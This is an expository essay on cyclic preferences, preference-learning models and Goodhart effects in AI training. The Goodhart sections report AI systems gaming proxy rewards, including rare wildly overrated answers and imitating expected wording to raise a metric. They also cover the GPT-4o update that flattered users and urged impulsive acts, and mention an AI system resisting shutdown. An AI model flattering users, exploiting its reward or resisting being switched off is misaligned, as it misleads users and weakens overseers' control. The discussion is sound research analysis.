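Nora's smoking can have the same structure. On Monday she may prefer smoking today and quitting tomorrow to quitting today. If she acts on the same preference every morning, she will smoke for years, although she never preferred that to quitting.

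One reply is that each step harms the self-torturer, even if he can't feel the difference. Suppose the pain at setting 1,000 is worse for him than $10 million is good, and that the harms of the steps add up to the harm of the whole. Then the steps, on average, harm him more than the $10,000 payments benefit him, so at least one step leaves him worse off overall and the first claim is false. He may have no way to tell which step it is. Quinn's own advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it.

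In the 1990s Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used series of pains to challenge the transitivity of "better than" itself. A simplified version of these spectrum arguments has four premises:

1. Any pain is better than a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long.
2. A series of such small reductions leads from torture to a mild itch.
3. A mild itch, however long it lasts, is better than two years of torture.
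4. "Better than" is transitive.

The first, second and fourth premises imply that two years of torture are better than some very long itch, which contradicts the third.

The reply about real harm applies here too. Each step back from the itch to the torture makes the pain slightly worse but halves its length. If the small increases in intensity do real harm, at some step the shorter duration may not make up for it, and the first premise fails there. The third premise is also open to doubt, because after 40 doublings two years become more than two trillion, and nobody can imagine itching for that long.

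Temkin can answer that the losses need not add up. In his view, what matters can depend on which options we compare, so duration may matter a lot when we compare similar pains and little when we compare torture with an itch. The reply that losses add up therefore seems stronger against the self-torturer, whose pain only increases, than against the spectrum arguments, where intensity and duration change in opposite directions.

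### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational goes back to Frank Ramsey, and Donald Davidson and colleagues developed it in 1955. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop carrying A.

1. She pays 10 cents to swap A for C.
2. She pays 10 cents to swap C for B.
3. She pays 10 cents to swap B for A.

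She has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can begin again. This requires several assumptions:

- She will pay something for each exchange, however much she has already paid.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout, and A is the same option to her however she came to have it.
- She judges each offer on its own, without thinking about the next.

She might avoid the money pump by refusing to pay. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson replies that if she prefers C to A, she should be willing to pay some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to swap A for C. She might say instead that getting A back for 30 cents is worse if she could have kept it for nothing than if she couldn't. Gustafsson applies much the same test as Broome did to Maurice, and thinks it can't be rational to prefer one of these outcomes to the other.

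Foresight is a better escape. If the collector knows about all three offers, she can reason backwards from the last. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with A and having paid 30 cents. Refusing the second means keeping C and having paid 10 cents. She prefers C to A, so she will refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C for 10 cents. She prefers that to keeping A, so she makes one trade, stops, and is no worse off by her own preferences.

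Later versions of the pump work against people with foresight. In *Money pump with foresight* (2000), the dealer is persistent. In the version of this pump that Gustafsson sets out, the dealer repeats offers that the collector refuses, up to a total of three. But backward reasoning then assumes that she would trust herself to choose rationally even after she had chosen irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) calls that assumption implausible and uses decisions in which each recommended choice ends the trading. Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump is of this kind. For the collector, it works like this:

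1. The dealer offers to let her keep A and leave for 10 cents.
2. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, free of charge, and let her leave.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to swap A for C, also free.

At the last offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is then a choice between A minus 10 cents and B. She pays if she prefers A to B by more than 10 cents' worth, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson extends the sequence so that the payment exceeds $1,000,000, provided that adding small amounts of money to the options would not change her preferences.

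A resolute collector could decide at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this for the same reason as Ivo's policy of remembering what he had turned down. But the collector's plan, unlike Ivo's policy, requires her to refuse something she prefers to what she has. At the last offer, she has to keep A even though she prefers C and no more offers will follow.

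Gustafsson has also proposed an argument in which the choices don't follow one another in time, so foresight and resolve wouldn't matter. Adrian Piper replies in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that this argument is faulty and that cyclical choice always involves a sequence.

Few people meet such a dealer, but a cycle causes trouble even without one. If the collector can have any one of the three stamps, she will prefer another to whichever she picks. Ivo's incomplete preferences still left him with careers that were not worse than any other, but the collector has no such option. The money pump is therefore a good argument against using cyclic preferences to make decisions, though it doesn't show which preference she should give up.

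Davidson later made a stronger claim, that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means. If a measurement of length showed one stick to be longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would not know what to make of it. He thought we should interpret "longer than" as transitive, and "preferred to" in the same way. This is good advice for an observer, who should suspect a misunderstanding before concluding that someone's preferences are cyclic. But it seems too strong as a claim about meaning, because we can understand the academic's three preferences and even predict them.

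### Tversky's experiment

In 1969 Amos Tversky reported an experiment designed to catch people in cycles like the academic's. He used five lotteries:

| Lottery | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |

Suppose someone chooses the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than 2/24, and otherwise chooses the one with the bigger prize. She then prefers a to b and b to d, but d to a. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder because it considers the attributes in order and ignores small differences in the first.

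Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight who mostly chose the bigger prize between neighbouring lotteries and the better chance of winning between a and e. They then chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weeks. People don't always make the same choice from the same pair, so Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also chooses X over Z at least half the time. He reported that five of the eight violated it by more than chance would explain. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in the statistical test, and their correction left only one clear violation.

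### Changing rankings or cyclic ones?

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that the condition can mislead. It imagines an adviser who meets a student three times a week at the alumni centre, the business library or the coffee shop. The adviser chooses the centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the centre, each two thirds of the time. These choices look like a cycle, but her ranking on any given day is transitive, because she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place.

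Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. If so, for any three options,

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

If someone's ranking varies but is transitive each time, she ranks X above Z whenever she ranks X above Y and Y above Z. Suppose she chooses X over Y 90% of the time and Y over Z 90% of the time. Both rankings must then hold together at least 80% of the time, so she must choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. In general, the sum of the first two probabilities minus the third cannot exceed 1. An adviser who chooses X over Y and Y over Z two-thirds of the time each, and X over Z one-third of the time, just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser who makes the first two choices 90% of the time each but chooses X over Z only 70% of the time violates it, because 0.9 + 0.9 −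 0.7 = 1.1, although her majority choices are transitive.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight people had choices outside the limits, but only one by more than chance would explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using Tversky's lotteries at 2007 prices and two new sets. Of the 54 sets of choices, 23 fitted the mixture model perfectly, and only two, both from the same student, violated it significantly.

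These results show that transitive preferences that vary can explain most of the data, but not that they do. Someone with truly cyclic preferences who chose against them by mistake a third of the time would produce the same percentages as the adviser. To decide between the explanations, we need to compare the mixture model with specific models of how cycles arise.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, did this for Tversky's experiment and four later ones with the same lotteries, adjusted for currency and inflation. Their threshold model ignores small differences, as Tversky's rule does. Their weighing model weighs the difference in chances against the difference in prizes, which can produce cycles if one large difference counts for more than the small ones that make it up. In the three experiments that tested everybody, a model that broke even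 the mixture model's limits had the strongest support for 20 of 77 people: 11 of 30 in one experiment, 8 of 29 in another, and only 1 of 18 in Regenwetter's. Across all five experiments, the weighing model explained many more of the apparent cycles than the threshold model did.

Ranyard and colleagues also used each person's other choices to predict whether they would violate weak stochastic transitivity. They found strong support for violations in 20 of the 29 people they expected to violate it, and in only 5 of the 31 others. So the pattern is stable, although a stable mixture of rankings could be predictable too. The lotteries were chosen to produce cycles, so a quarter is probably far too high an estimate for ordinary choices.

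Response times provide evidence that choice percentages alone can't, because they carry information about how strongly someone prefers an option. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) combined response times with choices in two datasets and found that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity could not be explained by any model of transitive preferences with noise.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which a reasonable-sounding rule leads to a cycle. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three amounts with equal probability:

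- A pays £2, £4 or £9.
- B pays £1, £6 or £8.
- C pays £3, £5 or £7.

If we draw from each lottery independently, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Anyone who always picks whichever of two lotteries is more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, although all three pay £5 on average.

These cycles and Tversky's come from comparing options side by side. Someone who first gives each option an overall value and then compares the values can't form a cycle unless the values change. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) makes the same connection in its title. It describes violations as rare and disputed, but reports finding some.

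### What a single score does to a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score, so it can't represent a cycle. Suppose people compare three chatbot answers, with 100 comparisons for each pair, and 60% prefer A to B, 60% B to C, and 60% C to A. The model fits best when its scores predict the right total number of wins for each answer. Each answer wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, 60 against one rival and 40 against the other. Equal scores also predict 100 wins, 50 against each rival, so the model gives all three answers the same score, just as it would if people found them equally good.

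Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit is always the closest single-score approximation to the observed preferences, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. When there is a cycle, this weighting alone can determine the ranking. If the percentages stay the same but people compare A with B 200 times instead of 100, the best scores become about 0.08 for A, 0 for C and −0.08 for B. The model then ranks A above C and C above B, although the majority prefers the opposite in both cases.

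### Who has the cycle?

The 60% majorities could arise in several ways:

- The raters have different rankings. Of 300 people, 80 might rank the answers ABC from best to worst, 80 BCA and 80 CAB, with 20 each for ACB, BAC and CBA. Then 180 of the 300 prefer A to B, and the same number prefer B to C and C to A, although nobody has cyclic preferences.
- Each rater's ranking changes from time to time, like the adviser's.
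- Each rater has the cycle but chooses against it 40% of the time.

The pooled percentages are the same in every case, so claims that human feedback for AI systems is cyclic are hard to interpret. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes people's preferences as varied and often cyclic, citing Tversky among others. But Tversky studied repeated choices by individuals, and differences among raters can produce a cycle in the pooled data that no individual has. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on preferences, lists cycles and differences between annotators as separate problems for the Bradley–Terry model. Neither paper shows that individual raters have cyclic preferences about chatbot answers. Pooling is the simpler explanation, since it requires only that people disagree.

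### Methods without a single score

Some models can fit cycles whatever their source. Huang and colleagues keep a score for each answer and add a cyclic part to each comparison. In the simplest version, we can picture each answer as a point on a circle, with the cyclic part proportional to the sine of the angle between two points. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart, each leads the next by the same amount. Multiplying the sine by 0.47 makes this lead about 0.41 in log odds, which gives the 60% in the example.

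An earlier model used only the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues prove that such a model, with any fixed number of dimensions, can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Adding a score solves this, because such an answer can have a very high score. On RewardBench 2, a test of models that judge answers, the combined model improved accuracy by 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. This modest gain doesn't show that raters have cyclic preferences, since a more flexible model could also fit other patterns that a single score misses.

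*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) separates the part of the log odds that fits a ranking from the cyclic part. Suppose the log odds are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. They add up to 1.2 round the circle, so the cyclic part is a third of that, 0.4, for each pair. Subtracting it leaves 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and −0.2 for C over A, which exactly fit scores of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The method shows how much of the data a ranking can explain. Okahara and colleagues applied it to dominance among animals, and they note that other researchers have traced cycles to mixtures of transitive rankings.

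A system can also choose an answer without using scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, the system looks for a way of answering that no other way would beat on average. If it always gave A in the example, a rival that always gave C would win 60% of the time. If it gave each answer a third of the time, no rival could win more than half the time.

Whether that is a good solution depends on where the cycle comes from. If the 300 raters disagree with each other, each answer is the favourite of 100 of them, and a system that could identify each rater's group could give everyone their favourite. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify such groups, so rankings of three or more are necessary. If individual raters have cyclic preferences, they have no favourite. Asking the same person about all three pairs several times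 would help to distinguish these cases, but collecting single votes from more people can't.

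## Goodhart effects: what happens when a measure of preference is optimised

A score that summarises people's comparisons fairly well can still become unreliable when a system tries to raise it. The score is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what people value. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

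Not every inaccurate proxy fails in this way. If a score is always three points too high, the option with the highest score is still the best one, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore counts a reward as misspecified only when it fails to preserve the order of the true preferences. Even then, the reward may do good if nobody optimises it very hard. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a system that gives one of three answers:

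| Answer | How often | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward gives a weight of 0.6 to acceptability and 0.4 to the spurious feature, which might be flattery. Across the system's usual answers, higher rewards go with higher acceptability, because the third answer is rare. Now suppose we keep the reward fixed, generate several answers, and choose the one with the highest reward. With one answer, the average acceptability is 0.74. With five it rises to 0.84, because we usually get the first answer. With a hundred it falls to 0.47, because the third answer turns up 87% of the time and has the highest reward whenever it does.

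### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of Goodhart effects. Suppose the manager of Nora's canteen wants people to enjoy their lunch, and judges this by the ratings they leave.

Some ratings are lucky. A stew may score well because it was served on a sunny Friday, so a manager who picks the top-rated dish selects partly for luck. This is regressional Goodhart. If quality and luck are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a dish is its lead over the average rating multiplied by

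variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of luck).

When true quality and rating error have equal variance, a dish rated 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but the higher-rated dish is still likely to be better, and the manager can allow for luck by discounting high ratings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form of Goodhart effect is the easiest to overcome.

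In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to cases unlike any that people have observed. If diners have tried soups with between one and three grams of salt and preferred the saltier ones, a straight line fitted to their ratings predicts that they will like ten grams even more. The model is too simple in this case, but sometimes the relationship itself changes, as when larger portions please people only until they are full.

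Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes a measure without changing what it is meant to measure. People who enjoy a dish leave clean plates. If a manager halves the portions, the plates come back cleaner, although nobody enjoys lunch more. Serving lunch an hour later would make people hungrier, so they might enjoy the food more and leave less of it, but clean plates would then be weaker evidence of which dishes they like.

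Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone exploits a measure for aims that differ from those of the person using it. If a manager pays cooks a bonus for high ratings, a cook may hand out free cake with the rating forms to raise their score. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this effect to the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

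These mechanisms often occur together. Well-behaved noise makes the gains smaller than they look, but the other three can leave people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also be perfectly accurate about what it measures and leave out something else that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this case with four main assumptions:

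- A person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better to her.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- A system maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the proxy could not yet have been at its maximum.

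One example is a site that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the ranking system maximises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.

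Ignoring an attribute doesn't always do harm, though. If one good is worth twice as much as another for the same resources, however much of it we already have, we lose nothing by ignoring the other. So the theorem needs a further condition to show that optimising a proxy is bad.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines this problem with a simpler example. Someone values happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the true value of a state is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them so that

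2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. It reaches its maximum of about 4.25 at y = 0, where 2^x can be at most 19. The middle row for each starting point below shows how far happiness can rise before beauty has to fall.

| State | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First starting point | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Most happiness without losing beauty | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
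| Maximum of the proxy | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Second starting point | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Most happiness without losing beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Maximum of the proxy | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

From (3, 3), optimising the proxy lowers true value from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it raises true value from 4 to 4.25, but stopping at (4, 2) would give a much better result of 6, because gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness means losing two units of beauty. The best possible state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a true value of about 6.64.

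### When leaving something out does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their extra condition Compactness. Roughly, it requires that continuing to change the world in any one direction eventually exhausts the available resources or lowers utility below any chosen level, setting aside limits on how low each attribute can go. Given Compactness, they prove that optimising the proxy pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

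Neth criticises this condition as both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attribute may not be able to fall far enough to leave someone worse off. The example satisfies Compactness, but someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty can't go below zero. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. We could replace x + y with a function that ranks every state the same way but always lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser would still give up all beauty for happiness, but Compactness would no longer hold. Compactness therefore depends on more than the order of the states, so it seems to miss what goes wrong here.

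Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest true value, at least one ignored attribute is above its lowest level.
- Actual Balance: some ignored attribute is now above its lowest level, and every possible state in which it is at that level is worse than the present one.

Optimising the proxy never reaches the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and eventually makes things worse than they are now if Actual Balance holds. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, because the best state includes some beauty. It satisfies Actual Balance at (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2).

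Minimal Balance requires only that some states be best, and Actual Balance requires only an order, which may have gaps. Neither needs cardinal utilities, which people's preferences may not support. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we grant that things would be worse with no beauty at all, the theorem adds only that the optimiser will reach that state. This is still useful, because someone who chose happiness as a proxy might have expected the optimiser to stop sooner. We also can't infer from the conditions how long the harm takes to appear, since the model doesn't specify how the optimiser moves between states.

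Neth also calculates that optimising happiness instead of true value loses about 2.4 (6.64 − 4.25). Measuring beauty as well would let the optimiser maximise true value, so it is worth doing if the measuring itself reduces value by less than that. Compared with doing nothing, optimising happiness loses 1.75 from a starting point of (3, 3) but gains 0.25 from (2, 2). A proxy can therefore be worth using even when optimising it achieves much less than optimising true value would.

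### Rare but enormous errors

The size of the largest errors also matters. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains something that makes the scoring program add a huge random bonus. Among ten answers, usually none gets the bonus, and the top scorer is a good answer. Among 10,000 answers, about ten get it, and the one with the largest bonus wins whatever its quality, so the chosen answer is on average no better than one picked at random.

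An error is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off fast, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls off slowly. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy as true value plus error and consider only options that score above some threshold. If true value has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it and has a light enough tail, the expected true value of these options rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value instead returns to the average of all options as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is then almost certainly due to an extreme error.

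As a safeguard, companies that train language models on human feedback often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can barely move and still earn an arbitrarily high reward, with answers no better than before, by very occasionally giving a wildly overrated one. When they sampled the scores of two reward models (programs trained to predict human ratings), most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They warn that future reward models may differ, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of value.

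*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign version, in which the proxy's correlation with the goal disappears among the top options but the goal keeps rising, for example when value and error are both normally distributed and value has the larger variance. Optimisation may therefore still be helping after the correlation has vanished.

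Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that error is independent of value. In one of their examples, low-value options tend to have large errors, so selecting for a high score drives expected value to its minimum. Value falls faster in this example when the error has a lighter tail. We therefore can't predict the outcome from the weight of the tail without also knowing which options tend to have large errors.

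### Overoptimisation in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far one can optimise a learned proxy before it fails. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons to imitate it. They then optimised the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the gold model. The gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

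They measured optimisation by a distance d, which grows as the system's answers become less like its original ones. When they generated many answers and kept the top scorer, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

where α reflects the early benefit and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. They found this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the system itself to earn more reward, the formula was d(α − β log d).

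Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as when a reward model keeps favouring longer answers after length has stopped helping. They thought the systems were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. They also treated the gold model as correct, so their experiments can't reveal any gap between people's ratings and what they value.

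*Optimizing the Score* reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can rise and then fall as optimisation continues, but can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It also describes a 2026 case in which one change to a prompt raised a measure of how well a system's stated reasons matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had learned to imitate the wording, but was no more precise at identifying defects.

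A reward error can also do harm when the overrated answer doesn't get the highest reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training and finds that some help. But if a bad answer gets a middling reward that is above the system's current average, training can stall around that answer and take much longer to reach the good ones. A reward model's usefulness for training therefore depends on more than its accuracy.

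### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

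Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and went ahead. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the earlier version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

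The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on the same sort of evidence: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comparisons of two answers, and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, both the training and the trial will favour them. The users may have been sincere, since someone can like each flattering answer and still not want an adviser who flatters her, just as Nora can enjoy each cigarette and still want to quit. But several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

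### Building in the uncertainty

Stuart Armstrong thinks that in many such cases the problem is the choice of what to maximise, rather than maximising itself. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* illustrates this with an AI system that can spend 1,000 units on 1,005 variables, all of which start at zero. The system knows five variables that people care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Spending s on a variable raises it to √s, so returns diminish.

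Armstrong also makes some of the variables more expensive. Without that complication, the results are:

| What the system maximises | Each of the 5 | Each of the other 1,000 | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

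The first system neglects everything its proxy leaves out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would predict. The second still lacks information about which variables matter, but it spends two thirds of its budget on the uncertain ones. The third suits someone who thinks a world is bad if it lacks any one important thing, however much it has of the rest.

This depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty. If spending s raised a variable by s, the second system would put its whole budget into the five known variables again, since a unit spent on any other has only a one-in-ten chance of doing good. The choice of utility function also matters. When some variables take 40 times as much spending to raise, the system that maximises the average spends very little on them. The system that maximises the minimum also neglects them when there are only a few, because people may well not care about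 any of them. Once there are about 40, people almost certainly care about at least one, so the system has to treat them all as important.

The example is a good argument that expected utility maximisers don't have to ignore what they can't measure. But Armstrong acknowledges that it supplies the list of 1,005 variables in advance, which somebody would have to compile in reality. If beauty isn't on the list, the system can't give it a probability of one in ten. The example also assumes that people want more of every variable, whereas in reality it may be unclear whether they want more or less of something they seem to care about. Readers added that the method doesn't deal with people who exploit the system, or with values that change.

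Armstrong tried a weaker assumption in *All I know is Goodhart*, that a system knows only that maximising its proxy would turn out worse than some default course of action. The proxy's errors then no longer cancel out on average, and maximising it may no longer be the system's best plan. A reader objected that the system might find another plan that exploits the proxy differently, because ruling out one plan reveals little about the others. That objection seems right unless the system also knows something about what bad plans have in common.

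### Stopping, switching and asking

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that penalising departures from the original model worked much like stopping early, though they thought this might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward prevents the failure they describe. Neither method identifies the right place to stop. In an example from the discussion of *All I know is Goodhart*, someone values x + 2y but measures only x, and resources limit x + y to 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, true value rises from 22 to 30 as x rises to 10, then drops to 20 as x rises to 20 and y falls to 0. She should not optimise at all if resources have already run out at the start, and should never stop if they are unlimited.

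Neth therefore suggests watching for signs that things are getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, but not measuring it. The direction can still be hard to tell when harm is delayed or has other causes, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Making the system's preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory wouldn't help, because a system that consistently maximises the wrong thing also satisfies them.

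Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. A system could leave unmeasured attributes as they are, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. From (3, 3), it would hold beauty at 3 and stop at a true value of 6.58. Or people could keep changing the proxy to favour whatever gives the most value for the resources it uses. At (4, 2), a small amount of resources would produce about four times as much beauty as happiness, so beauty should be in the next proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best state under certain assumptions. Neth objects that the designer has to know how much each attribute matters in every state, and with that knowledge would not need a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps, but they may all leave out the same thing.

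Continuing to question people is less exact but more practical, because they can often notice that something is missing before they can measure it. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh comparisons k times during training, instead of once, would add βd log k to the final score, if α and β stayed the same. New comparisons correct the proxy where the system's outputs have become unlike those people compared before, but they don't remove the effect of ordinary noise. The questions also have to vary. OpenAI could have collected many more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without finding out what its testers had noticed, and it has since said that it will give such judgements more weight and hold back releases because of them. Asking again helps only while people's answers are independent of the system, which may itself be changing what they prefer.

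## When satisfying preferences does not serve what people value

Suppose Nora's preferences are coherent, and an assistant knows exactly what they are and serves them rather than a proxy. The assistant could still do her no good if what she prefers isn't good for her.

On the preference theory of welfare, satisfying people's preferences can't fail to serve what they value, because being well off consists in getting what one prefers. Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most defenders also think satisfying a stronger desire does more good. A desire is satisfied if the desired state comes about, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out. The theory explains why a clarinet would benefit Ivo, who wants one, but not Nora, who doesn't, without needing a list of what makes a life good.

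### Getting what one wants and gaining nothing

People sometimes want things because of mistaken beliefs. Suppose Nora is allergic to nuts and orders soup without knowing that it contains them. She gets the soup she wanted and ends up in hospital. A preference theorist can answer that Nora ranks whole states of affairs and puts "soup, then hospital" near the bottom. This answer works less well when the mistake has shaped what someone wants for its own sake. Suppose Ivo has longed to play in an orchestra since he saw a film about one at twelve, and he hates the life once he has it. It is hard to believe that getting the job was good for him, even on the first day.

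Other preferences have too little to do with the person's own life. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting them to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowledge. If every desire counts, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He suggests counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. It is hard to tell which desires those are, though. Nora's wish that her sister stop smoking seems to be about her sister's life, but her wish to be someone who helped her sister stop is about her own.

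Preferences can also adapt to poor circumstances. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy before a government programme reached them. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, a water pump would have done these women little good until they wanted one, and teaching people not to want something helps them as much as providing it.

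Not all adaptation is suspicious. Someone who at forty gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to prefer coaching has probably done well. Elster distinguishes unnoticed adaptation from a deliberate effort to change what one wants. That distinction helps, but it concerns a preference's origin, and a preference with a bad origin may still be for something good. A bad origin is a reason to look more closely at what the person is missing.

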